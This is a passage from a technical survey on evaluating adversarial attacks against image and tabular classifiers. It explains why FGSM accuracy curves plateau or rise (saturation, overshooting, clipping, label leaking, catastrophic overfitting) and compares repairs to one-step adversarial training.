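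Simonetto and colleagues attack only the class that a real attacker would want to disguise, here the botnet records, and compute accuracy on that class alone. A plateau could therefore also come from a classifier that always answers "botnet", which would score 100% at every perturbation budget. To rule this out, a reader also needs the model's accuracy on legitimate traffic.

The same caution applies to malware detection. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran the combined attack on files described by 24,222 features. No model lost more than two points of accuracy, and they call all the malware models "completely robust", but they also say that the number of features makes this dataset hard to attack. A search that needed more than 100 rounds to defeat RLN with 756 features may well need many more with 24,222.

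Other unusual curves on tabular data have had causes unrelated to unchangeable features. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), one attack's success rate fell at large budgets until the researchers adjusted its step size. The next section discusses another example, a plateau in fraud detection, along with one-step attacks.

### Flat success rates on medical images

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (April 2026), Curl, Ampomah and colleagues reported almost perfectly flat curves on medical images. They tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on chest X-rays and images of tissue samples, skin lesions and retinas, using seven attacks at five ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

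When the attacker could inspect the model (a white-box attack), average success stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% for the convolutional networks and between 99.5% and 100% for the transformers, even as the budget grew sixteenfold. Curl and colleagues conclude that success is decoupled from perturbation size, citing a correlation of only 0.03 between success rate and ℓ2 size across all 3,500 combinations of settings.

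For the transformers, saturation below the smallest budget explains the flat line better than decoupling does. If an attack succeeds on 99.5% of images at 2/255, larger budgets can add at most half a percentage point. The correlation between budget and success will be near zero for any model whose errors almost all lie within 2/255, even if success depends entirely on the budget between zero and 2/255. If success were decoupled from budget, it would be high even at 0.1/255, but Curl and colleagues tested nothing below 2/255.

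The roughly 6% of attacks on convolutional networks that failed need a different explanation. If saturation were the cause, no perturbation within 32/255 would make these undefended networks misclassify those images. That is hard to believe, because the undefended CIFAR-10 network above had almost no accuracy left at a quarter of that budget.

Attack failure accounts for at least part of the gap. Across both families, white-box FGSM succeeded 91.5% of the time and the iterative attacks at least 97.7%, so FGSM failed to find errors that exist on at least 6% of the images. An attack that combined gradients from several models succeeded 93.4% of the time. If the seven attacks count equally, FGSM and the combined-gradient attack produced more than half of the white-box failures.

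Most of the shortfall for the convolutional networks also comes from a single dataset. Their white-box success was 99.5% on skin lesions but only 79.6% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. CheXpert alone lowers the four-dataset mean by about five points. Each X-ray can show several of fourteen conditions, so success depends on how the evaluator combines fourteen predictions. Curl and colleagues suggest that this labelling explains the low success of attacks transferred between convolutional networks.

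A third explanation may matter more than either of these. Curl and colleagues define success as the share of inputs that the model misclassifies after the perturbation, so they also count images that it misclassified beforehand. They used models trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs "without fine-tuning", meaning with no further training on medical images. Such a model would have no basis for distinguishing tissue types. If its predictions were random among nine types, it would misclassify 89% of the images before any attack began, and that would already be counted as an 89% success rate.

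The transferred attacks fit this explanation well. When Curl and colleagues built the altered images on one transformer and tried them on another, average success was between 91.4% and 92.8% at every budget. Transferred attacks tend to be weak at 2/255, so this rate would be remarkably high for models that classified the unaltered images accurately. Six of the seven attack methods also had nearly the same average success when transferred, from 80.5% to 81.4% over both families, as one would expect if most of the errors were present before the attack. Clean accuracies, which can be measured at ε = 0 without any attack, would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give them.

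Curl and colleagues recommend reporting the size and visibility of the perturbation along with the success rate, which is good advice whichever explanation is right. For attacks without a budget, where success should always be 100%, Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the typical distance to an error instead of the success rate. Two models that both fail on every image at 2/255 look identical on a plot that starts there, even if one needs a perturbation ten times as large as the other to fail.

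## One-step attacks test a single point

Saturation cannot make measured accuracy rise, but a correctly implemented FGSM attack can. At a budget of ε, FGSM tests only one altered image, x + εs, where x is the original image and s is the list of gradient signs at x. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, so this image lies at the edge of the perturbation set, and FGSM tests no images closer to the original.

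The proof that the true curve can't rise relied on each perturbation set containing all the smaller ones. The sets of images FGSM tests aren't nested this way. At a budget of 0.2 it tests x + 0.2s, and at 0.4 it tests only x + 0.4s, even though the larger budget still permits the first image. Carlini and colleagues write that FGSM was meant to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, and they advise evaluators never to use it as their only attack.

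### Overshooting an error

Take an image with one pixel, of brightness 0.40, and a model with two classes. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class, so the model is right when the margin is positive. Suppose that brightening the pixel by t changes the margin to

m(t) = 1 − 10t + 20 · max(0, t − 0.2)

This is a very small neural network that uses the function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, a common building block of image classifiers. The margin starts at 1, falls to zero at t = 0.1, reaches −1 at t = 0.2 and climbs back to zero at t = 0.3, so the model is wrong between 0.1 and 0.3 and right again beyond 0.3. Darkening the pixel only increases the margin. At the original image, brightening the pixel raises the loss, so FGSM brightens it.

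| Budget | Pixel value that FGSM tests | Margin | FGSM | Perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | fails | fails |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | −1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 1 | fails | succeeds |

At a budget of 0.4, FGSM moves the input past the misclassified region and back into the correct class. A perfect attacker with the same budget would brighten the pixel by only 0.2, which is enough to cause an error.

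Re-entry requires at least one logit to change nonlinearly along the line. If every logit changed linearly, a wrong class that had overtaken the correct one would stay ahead of it. FGSM could still miss errors in a linear model with many classes, but without clipping, any example it caused the model to misclassify would stay misclassified at larger budgets.

As the budget grows, some images in the test set enter an error region while others leave one. FGSM accuracy rises if more images leave than enter. If equal numbers enter and leave, the curve is flat, which an evaluator could easily mistake for saturation.

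### Evidence from real networks

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found a reversal of this kind in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They tested budgets from 1 to 40 brightness levels on 1,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack. FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets, while iterative attacks, which took more one-level steps as the budget grew, soon reached 100%. At 16 levels, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of the images and the iterative attacks on all of them, so FGSM missed errors on 27.7%. Dong, Liao and colleagues attribute FGSM's decline to its assumption that the decision boundary is linear, which is a poor approximation over long distances.

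Inception v3 was trained normally, without any attacked images, so a defence or an unusual training method can't explain the result. When the researchers showed the same altered images to a different network, ResNet-152, the success rate kept growing with the budget, so the larger perturbations were not harmless in general. Re-entry depends on where a particular network's errors lie along the line, and another network may have errors at quite different distances.

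Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, had already run into the problem while looking for the shortest step that would fool two ImageNet networks at once. Bisection, a faster search that repeatedly halves the range of possible step lengths, works only if every step longer than the shortest successful one also succeeds. Liu and colleagues instead tried step lengths at intervals of 0.1, because the successful images "may come from multiple intervals".

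A plot in the original FGSM paper supports only part of this picture. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the logits of all ten classes for a handwritten 4 from MNIST as they varied ε. They used a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The logits were visibly piecewise linear, following straight lines with occasional bends, and the errors occurred over long, unbroken ranges of ε instead of in tiny pockets. Both observations fit the one-pixel example.

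However, the trace shows no return to the correct class at large ε. The wrong predictions persisted and became more extreme as the input stopped resembling a digit. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that almost any sufficiently large step in the right direction succeeds. If that were true of every image, FGSM accuracy would fall and stay down. A trace of one digit in one network is weak evidence for such a general rule, and Inception v3 is a counterexample. The trace does show that an image doesn't always return to the correct class as ε grows, so a large budget alone is not enough to explain a reversal. The evaluator also has to check that individual images return to the correct class.

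Re-entry can be much more common in networks trained on FGSM images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that small steps along the FGSM direction were more effective attacks on these networks than large steps.

### Why the curve eventually goes flat

If the attack clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1, FGSM produces the same image at every budget ε ≥ 1. A pixel that starts at xᵢ reaches 1 at ε = 1 − xᵢ if the attack brightens it, or 0 at ε = xᵢ if the attack darkens it, and neither distance can exceed 1.

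Many altered images stop changing before ε = 1. In the picture (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) from the first section, with signs (+, −, +), the pixels reach their limits at budgets of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10. From 0.80 onwards the altered image is always (1, 0, 1), a black-and-white pattern of gradient signs. The height of the plateau is the share of test images for which the model gives such a pattern the original class. As the previous section showed, true accuracy at ε = 1 is zero for any model that outputs at least two classes, so any accuracy that remains on this plateau is due to attack failure.

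A plateau caused by clipping must also be exactly flat if the model is deterministic. Mandal (2023), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, reports FGSM accuracy on MNIST of 5.31% at ε = 1.0 and 5.23% at ε = 1.5. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the figures are 4.44% and 4.12%. The differences are only 8 and 32 images out of 10,000, but clipping to a range from 0 to 1 would have made them zero. Either the attack did not clip the images that way, the pixels were on a different scale, or some part of the test was random.

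The 5% that remained on MNIST was not robustness in any case. PGD brought accuracy down to 1.18% at a budget of only 0.3, where FGSM had left it at 72.74%. (Clean accuracy differed slightly between the two tests, 99.0% and 99.2%, so the networks may not have been identical.)

Without clipping, the image keeps changing forever, but the prediction of a ReLU network eventually stops changing. Consider the images x + ts as t grows:

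1. Each unit in the first layer receives a quantity of the form a + bt, which changes sign at most once. Beyond the last of these sign changes, every first-layer output is either zero or a straight-line function of t.
2. From there on, the second layer also receives straight-line functions of t, and each of these changes sign at most once more. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.
3. The network has finitely many units, so beyond some step length all the sign changes are over. The logit of each class k is then a straight line, zₖ(t) = aₖ + bₖt.
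4. Two different straight lines cross at most once. After the last crossing, the class with the steepest upward slope bₖ has the highest logit at every larger t. (If two classes share the steepest slope, the one with the larger aₖ wins.)

Each image therefore has a step length beyond which its prediction stays constant. Because the test set is finite, one of these lengths is the longest, and the FGSM curve is flat beyond it.

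Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, reach a closely related result using geometry. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear within each, so a ray from the origin eventually stays in one region. They prove that, under a mild condition, the model's confidence in its predicted class approaches 100% along almost every such ray. The result covers convolutional and residual networks, as well as max and average pooling, but not smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. They note that it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. The result matters mainly for unclipped attacks and tabular data.

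The height of this plateau depends on the slopes far from the original image, but FGSM sets its direction using the slopes at that image. In the one-pixel example, the margin's slope is −10 at first and +10 at the end. If the pixel could brighten without limit, FGSM would fail at every budget above 0.3. On a test set of such images, measured accuracy would be 100% at all those budgets, although true accuracy is zero at any budget above 0.1.

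### A plateau in credit-card fraud detection

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, used FGSM to disguise fraudulent card payments in a dataset of 284,807 transactions, including 492 frauds. Before the attack, the model flagged 92% of the frauds in the test set (a recall of 0.92). Recall fell as the budget grew, reached 0.56 at ε = 2.2 and then stayed there. They conclude that FGSM has a "maximum attack effectiveness threshold", beyond which larger perturbations do no further damage.

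The model under attack was logistic regression, for which FGSM finds the worst case exactly. The model multiplies each feature of a transaction by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score z, and flags the transaction as fraud if z is positive. To disguise a fraud, FGSM lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by ε. The score becomes

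z(ε) = z(0) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A fraud with an initial score of z(0) reaches the threshold at ε = z(0)/‖w‖₁. If ‖w‖₁ were 5, a fraud with a score of 10 would reach it at ε = 2, and one with a score of 30 at ε = 6.

Every fraud has a finite score, so recall must eventually fall to zero. It can stay flat for a while if no fraud has a score in the corresponding range, as with the grey cards in the previous section, but it cannot stay at 0.56 permanently. The proposed threshold therefore can't be a property of FGSM acting on this model.

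The scaling of the features does not make the claim correct. Fok and colleagues print one altered transaction, whose time changes from 48,884.0 to 48,886.2 and whose amount changes from 19.73 to 17.53, so these two features were evidently in their raw units. The other 28 features are anonymous combinations of the original transaction details, and for 22 of them the change of 2.2 is larger than the original value. A budget of 2.2 is trivial for the time of a payment but large for most of the anonymous features. Fok and colleagues remark that time and amount remain "nearly unchanged" and infer that the perturbations target the abstract features, but FGSM moved all 30 features by the same 2.2. Rescaling a feature changes its weight and the meaning of ε, and it may spread the scores out so that some frauds need a much larger budget, but the score remains linear.

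Two explanations that the study offers also fail. The first is that large perturbations make frauds unrealistic and easier for anomaly detection to catch, but the recall figures come from the logistic regression alone. The second is that the samples move past the decision boundary, where further changes have no effect. That describes the frauds the model already misses, but it can't explain why the model still catches the other 56%.

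The flat recall curve comes from the logistic regression. The study used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, only to test whether the 36 frauds that had evaded the logistic regression would also evade another model, and 34 did. A random forest could also have produced a permanent plateau, because each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, and the votes stop changing once every feature has moved past its last threshold.

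If the curve really is flat over a long range, the most likely cause is how the attack was implemented. When the model assigns probability p to a fraud, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is (p − 1) times the weights. In single precision, p rounds to exactly 1 when the score exceeds about 17, and in double precision when it exceeds about 37. Software that calculates the gradient from the rounded probability then gets zero, so FGSM leaves the transaction unchanged at every budget. Clipping each feature to some range could also flatten the curve, although none of the features in the printed transaction had hit a limit at 2.2.

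An evaluator can tell these causes apart by looking at the frauds the model still catches at a large budget. If the attack left them unchanged, the gradient was zero, and if their features are at fixed limits, clipping stopped the attack. Computing z(0)/‖w‖₁ for every fraud is even simpler and gives the true curve for unclipped features without running an attack.

### Trying every step length

An evaluator can easily fix overshooting by trying many step lengths along the FGSM line, up to ε, and counting the image as misclassified if any of them causes an error. In the one-pixel example, a search at a budget of 0.4 in steps of 0.05 finds errors at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, using only one gradient and eight predictions. For 8-bit images, steps of one brightness level cover every whole-level image on the line, which takes 32 predictions at a budget of 32/255.

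The spacing between tested step lengths should stay the same at every budget. Suppose an evaluator always tries two step lengths, half the budget and the full budget. If the search succeeds at a budget of 0.2, where it tests 0.1 and 0.2, but fails at 0.8, where it tests 0.4 and 0.8, measured accuracy can rise. With fixed spacing, a larger budget includes every step length tested at smaller budgets, so the curve can only fall or stay level. The search may still miss a narrow error region between two tested points, unless the steps cover every possible pixel value.

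The larger weakness is that the search follows a single line. A CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² combinations of plus and minus signs, and FGSM uses one. Suppose the nearest error requires brightening one pixel and darkening its neighbour, but the gradient at the original image is positive for both. The search brightens both pixels at every step length, so it never reaches that error.

Some lines contain errors only far from the original image. Liu and colleagues searched along the gradient itself, keeping the relative sizes of its components, which FGSM discards. For each of their 100 images, they found a step that fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152, two ImageNet networks. For some images, the typical change per pixel (the root mean square) was as large as 81 brightness levels out of 255. An iterative attack could fool any one of their networks with a typical change of less than 2 levels. Fooling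 two networks with the same step is harder, which makes the comparison inexact, but it shows that the nearest error can be much closer than the first error along a particular line. A plateau that remains after a line search may therefore still be due to the attack failing to find errors.

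## Training that makes small perturbations more harmful than large ones

In an ordinary network such as Inception v3, FGSM overshoots the perturbations that cause errors on some images. Training a network on FGSM images can make FGSM overshoot on most of the test set. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. Its accuracy under FGSM was 38% at a budget of 3/255 and 91% at 5/255, while PGD reduced it to below 0.2% at both budgets.

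### What one-step training rewards

Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner problem is to find the most damaging permitted version of each training image, and the outer problem is to adjust the parameters to lower the loss on these images. The parameters change after every batch, so the developer has to solve the inner problem again each time. PGD solves it fairly well but makes training about ten times slower than normal because it needs several gradients per image, while FGSM needs only one.

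FGSM training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at a single point, x + εs. Some developers also include the original image in the training loss, but neither version includes any image between x and x + εs. The one-pixel model from the previous section has a margin of 1 at the original image, −1 after a change of 0.2 and 1 again after a change of 0.4. With a training budget of 0.4, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31 at both the original image and the FGSM image, so FGSM training has little to correct. The true inner maximum is 1.31, at a change of 0.2, where the model is wrong.

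Training also changes the attack, because FGSM takes its direction from the network's own gradient. Training can therefore reduce the loss in two ways. It can make the network resist the worst images, or it can bend the loss near the original image so that FGSM picks an image that does little harm. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) argued that one-step training ends up with the second solution. In this form of gradient masking, small curved regions of the loss around the training images make FGSM's straight-line approximation inaccurate, so the attack produces weak perturbations and the network does not have to withstand strong ones.

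A simple check is to attack the network with perturbations computed on a different one. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) did this in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, using two 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and the other trained on one-step attacks. At a budget of 16 brightness levels, the second network had 81.5% accuracy against its own FGSM perturbations but 65.7% against those computed on the normal network, even though an attacker usually does best with the gradients of the network under attack. The normal network's perturbations were also stronger against the normal network itself, leaving 12.2% accuracy compared with 27.4% for the second network's perturbations. An iterative attack on the second network reduced its accuracy to 0%.

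Tramèr and colleagues proposed a one-step attack that begins with a small random move:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

The random move takes the image out of the curved patch before the attack computes its gradient, and the two moves together stay within ε. If α is half of ε, each pixel with a non-zero gradient ends up either ε away from its original value or back at that value. Like FGSM, this attack can still overshoot.

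### Label leaking

Some networks trained on FGSM images classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found this in Inception v3 networks trained on ImageNet with half the images in each batch replaced by attacked versions. They chose a perturbation size of up to 16 levels at random for each attacked image, because training with a fixed size had made networks robust only at that size. For comparison, they trained another network on a one-step attack that pushes each image toward the class with the lowest predicted probability, which doesn't require knowing the correct class.

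| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network misclassified about 11,700 of the 50,000 test images before the attack. At 8 levels, its accuracy was 12.1 points higher than before the attack, so FGSM must have corrected at least 6,050 of these mistakes. An evaluator who recorded the already misclassified images as errors at distance zero would have missed this, because accuracy could never exceed 76.6%.

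Kurakin and colleagues attribute the result to label leaking. FGSM calculates its gradient from the loss for the correct class, so the pattern of plus and minus signs depends on that class. One-step patterns are also simple and predictable, so a network that sees many of them in training can learn to recognise the class from the pattern. They say an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the altered image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not. They report that the effect vanishes if the attack doesn't use the true label. It also vanishes with iterative attacks, presumably because their patterns vary more.

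Their appendix contains good evidence for this explanation. They trained one network on ordinary FGSM and another on a version that uses the class the network predicts instead of the correct one. The two attacks produce the same altered image whenever the prediction is right. Yet after 90,000 training steps, the first network scored 85.3% against FGSM at 8 levels and the second only 40.9%, barely more than the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training. The true label evidently mattered a great deal, although the two training attacks would have differed on many images early in training, when the network still made frequent mistakes.

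Label leaking can also be too rare to notice from accuracy alone. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier from the original FGSM paper and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. FGSM caused far more errors than that, so accuracy under attack was still below clean accuracy.

Na and colleagues challenged this account. They trained a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network on the least-likely-class attack, which computes perturbations from the network's predictions rather than the correct labels. The network scored 92.3% on clean images, 86.0% under FGSM at 2 levels, and 95.2% under FGSM at 16 levels. They conclude that the effect is a natural result of adversarial training and suggest that the shape of the loss causes it. In a 20-layer network trained the same way, they measured the correlation between the gradients at the original image and the FGSM image. Averaged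 over 128 images, the correlation became slightly negative at budgets between 1 and 3 levels. Where it is negative, moving further in the original direction tends to lower the loss again.

This removes the true label only from the training attack; FGSM still used it at test time. When Na and colleagues tested the same network with the least-likely-class attack, accuracy rose from 88.3% at 2 levels to 90.7% at 16 but stayed below the clean 92.3%. The second row of the table above shows the same pattern, with a rise of 0.6 points between 2 and 8 levels. A reversal therefore doesn't require true labels, but in these experiments accuracy clearly exceeded the clean figure only when the test attack used them. This makes sense because an attack that doesn't use the true label has no obvious way to help a network predict it.

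The two explanations are also compatible. If a network has learned to recognise the correct class from an FGSM pattern, the loss must be low at the end of the FGSM step. If the loss also rises at the start of the step, it must fall again before the end. Na and colleagues show that this rise and fall can develop even when the network is never trained on a pattern made with the true label. They also found that the gradients at the two kinds of attacked image were similar, which may be why training on one affects the response to the other.

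### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network that was becoming robust suddenly loses its robustness to iterative attacks while its accuracy under the training attack jumps. This happens on both the training and test sets, because the network overfits to the weak attack used in training rather than to the training images.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* tracked the collapse batch by batch in an 18-layer PreAct-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. The network collapsed around epoch 13, where an epoch is one pass through the training set of 196 batches. The researchers went back to the network saved at epoch 12, trained it for four more epochs, and repeatedly measured accuracy after 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM step. They also estimated the distance to the nearest error with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest way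 across a decision boundary.

1. Until about batch 140 the network was robust to 10-step PGD, and longer FGSM steps did more damage than shorter ones.
2. Between batches 140 and 392, PGD accuracy dropped to zero and errors moved much closer to the original images. Accuracy after 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM step rose to nearly the same level, so no part of the FGSM line was an effective attack any more.
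3. From batch 392 to the end, PGD accuracy remained at zero. Accuracy after 20% of the step began to fall, because a new decision boundary had formed across the FGSM line, between the original image and the end of the step.

The FGSM curve is therefore high and nearly flat during the second stage, which looks like saturation even though the network is losing all its robustness. The reversal appears only afterwards, with accuracy lowest at about 20% of the full step (1.6/255) and rising as the step gets longer. The network rarely recovers by itself because training continues to test it only at the full step, where it is already correct.

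Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) found a similar result in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. When catastrophic overfitting occurred in their experiments, input gradients grew and the perturbations from 7-step PGD shrank, as measured by the average sum of the absolute pixel changes. Small perturbations fooled the network while larger ones did not. They called this decision boundary distortion, in which a network classifies both the original image and the full FGSM image correctly but misclassifies some images between them.

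They also tried to remove the cause by finding, for each training image, the smallest fraction k of the FGSM step that produced an error, and training on the image perturbed by that fraction instead of the full step. This prevented the distortion, which is better evidence than the measurements alone that the fixed step length is part of the problem. The search requires extra predictions because it tries several fractions for every image.

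Teymourian and colleagues measured how large the resulting reversal can be by comparing CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM with ones trained with 10-step PGD, using a training budget of 8/255.

| Training attack | Test attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| FGSM | PGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
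| PGD | FGSM | 70.9% | 64.1% | 50.9% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| PGD | PGD | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |

The rise from 38.2% to 91.3% proves that FGSM missed errors on at least 53% of the test images at 5/255. Testing with PGD raises this lower bound to 91%. At 9/255, the FGSM-trained network looks better than the PGD-trained one when both are tested only with FGSM.

Loss plots help explain the dip. In collapsed networks, Teymourian and colleagues found that the loss had a bump close to the original image and flattened out further along the FGSM direction. The bump appeared on CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, while networks with ordinary training showed no consistent pattern. They call the underlying problem epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network does well at particular perturbation sizes and badly at others. When they trained with larger budgets, the peak in FGSM accuracy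 also moved to larger budgets, which is consistent with the network having fitted to the size of the training perturbations.

The curvature also appears slightly before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the angle between the gradients at the start and end of the attack. In one FGSM training run, the two gradients began to diverge around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy became visible.

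A collapse in robust accuracy does not always make small perturbations more harmful than large ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* also describes a network trained with single-step DeepFool, which chooses a different perturbation size for each image. PGD accuracy fell from epoch 36 onwards and reached zero around epoch 65. The training attack's perturbations became so small that they stopped working, but no new boundary formed across the attack direction, and longer steps remained more harmful than shorter ones. Neither that study nor Teymourian and colleagues claim to fully explain why the collapse starts.

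### Repairs to one-step training

Most fixes either vary the perturbations or keep the loss close to linear around each input. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, added random noise of up to ε to each pixel before the FGSM step, then clipped the total perturbation to the budget. This random start raises the budget at which training collapses but doesn't prevent the collapse. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed at budgets above 5/255, and training with a random start collapsed above 8/255.

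The same researchers then left out the clipping, so training perturbations could exceed the budget. This extended the working range to 11/255 and raised accuracy at 8/255 from 43.6% to 47.6% under PGD with 50 steps and ten starts. De Jorge and colleagues (2022) went further in *Make Some Noise* with N-FGSM, a method that adds noise of up to 2ε and does not clip the total perturbation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, dealt with the curvature directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

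λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)))

Here η is random noise within the budget, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients point the same way. It discourages the bending that causes the collapse, but it requires extra gradient calculations, which offset some of the computation saved by using FGSM.

Adaptive methods change the step length. SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, treats the loss along the FGSM line as a parabola. Let r be the slope at the end of a step of length α, divided by the slope at the start. The top of the parabola is then at

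α* = α / (1 − r)

The loss should peak at twice the step length if the slope has halved (r = 0.5), and halfway along the step if the slope has fully reversed (r = −1). In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps α* at 2ε. It draws a random step between zero and α* for each pixel. It estimates r from gradients that training already computes, averaged over recent batches, so it adds almost no computation.

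The 2026 SORA paper compares four of these fast methods on CIFAR-10. ATAS sets step sizes based on the size of recent gradients. MultiGrad changes only the pixels whose gradients have the same sign across several random starts. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 10-step PGD, apparently at the same budget as in training.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
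| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5% | 87.3 / 41.9% | 86.9 / 12.1% | 83.9 / 8.9% |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5% | 80.6 / 43.3% | 73.5 / 36.7% | 74.9 / 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4% | 79.1 / 48.7% | 69.4 / 37.5% | 61.2 / 29.2% |
| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9% | 79.9 / 48.6% | 72.2 / 37.3% | 67.7 / 27.1% |

MultiGrad, ATAS, N-FGSM and SORA all work at 4/255. At 16/255, MultiGrad has collapsed completely and ATAS has lost most of its robustness, while N-FGSM and SORA are still robust. At that budget, N-FGSM has about two points more robust accuracy than SORA but 6.5 points less clean accuracy. Between 4/255 and 12/255, the robust accuracies of N-FGSM and SORA are too close to separate. On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step length almost throughout training, so the random variation probably contributes more there than the parabola does.

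The differences are much larger on PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue samples. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy at 8/255 and N-FGSM only 1.9%. Teymourian and colleagues conclude that SORA works across datasets with a single group of settings. This fairly describes their results, but they chose two of SORA's three settings using PathMNIST, while the headline comparison uses the settings that N-FGSM's inventors recommended. When they tuned N-FGSM, its PGD accuracy on PathMNIST rose from 18.8% to 37.1%, still below SORA's 45.6%, and the new settings lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nine points. SORA is also sensitive to its settings, and raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered its PGD accuracy on PathMNIST to 19.9%.

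Ten steps of PGD can also overstate the success of a repair, as N-FGSM scored 18.8% under PGD but 1.9% under AutoAttack. One-step training is also still slightly less effective than PGD training, which takes more computation. In the test at 17/255, the SORA network trained at 8/255 scored 14.2% under PGD, compared with 17.0% for the PGD-trained network.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which adds FGSM images built on other, fixed networks, whose gradients don't change as the defended network trains. When Na and colleagues tried this on their 110-layer network, the reversal disappeared, and FGSM accuracy was 84.1% at 2 levels and 72.9% at 16. But the network was still not very robust, since its accuracy under an iterative attack at 4 levels rose only from 9.2% to 21.1%.

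### Two effects on the FGSM and PGD curves

Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting both make FGSM look weak, but they affect the curves differently.

| Test | Label leaking | Catastrophic overfitting after FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM using the correct class | Accuracy can exceed clean accuracy over a wide range of budgets | Accuracy dips at a small budget, peaks nearer the training budget, then falls |
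| FGSM using the predicted class | Accuracy above the clean figure should disappear | The dip and the peak should remain |
| PGD | Accuracy falls as the budget grows | Accuracy is close to zero even at small budgets |

The second row follows from how FGSM works. If the network classifies an image correctly, the predicted class is the correct class, so both versions of the attack produce the same altered image. Switching to the predicted class can therefore change the results only on images the network originally got wrong, which are the ones that push accuracy above the clean figure. Kurakin and colleagues recommend the switch for evaluating robustness, but it would not have exposed the collapsed network in the SORA experiments, because the dip and peak come mostly from images the network originally got right.

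The PGD curve separates the two effects less cleanly, because a network that leaks labels can also have little robustness. Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely-class network scored around 74% against one-step attacks, but under the iterative version it fell to 29.1% at 2 levels and 1.5% at 16. Copies of the network saved earlier in training are more informative, because catastrophic overfitting makes PGD accuracy drop sharply, often within an epoch or two, while FGSM accuracy jumps. Label leaking can occur without this drop in PGD accuracy.

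A network can also show both effects. Teymourian and colleagues note that FGSM accuracy sometimes exceeds clean accuracy after a collapse, so a high peak does not rule out catastrophic overfitting. The dip is the clearer sign, but it is easy to miss. In their FGSM-trained network, the dip lay below 5/255, and accuracy then fell steadily from 91% at 5/255 to 41% at 17/255. An FGSM curve starting at 5/255 would have had nothing unusual in its shape.

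## Gradient masking and vanishing gradients

FGSM missed most of the errors in the collapsed networks of the previous section, but PGD found them. In other networks, even PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, attacked models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. As the budget grew, the measured accuracy of two of these networks rose by more than 45 percentage points, although the attack was iterative and the networks had no defence.

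### Masking and attack failure

Gradient masking is a property of a model under a particular loss. It occurs at a given image when the perturbation set contains an error but the gradients of that loss do not lead an attack to it. An attack failure is the outcome of a single run that found no error although one existed.

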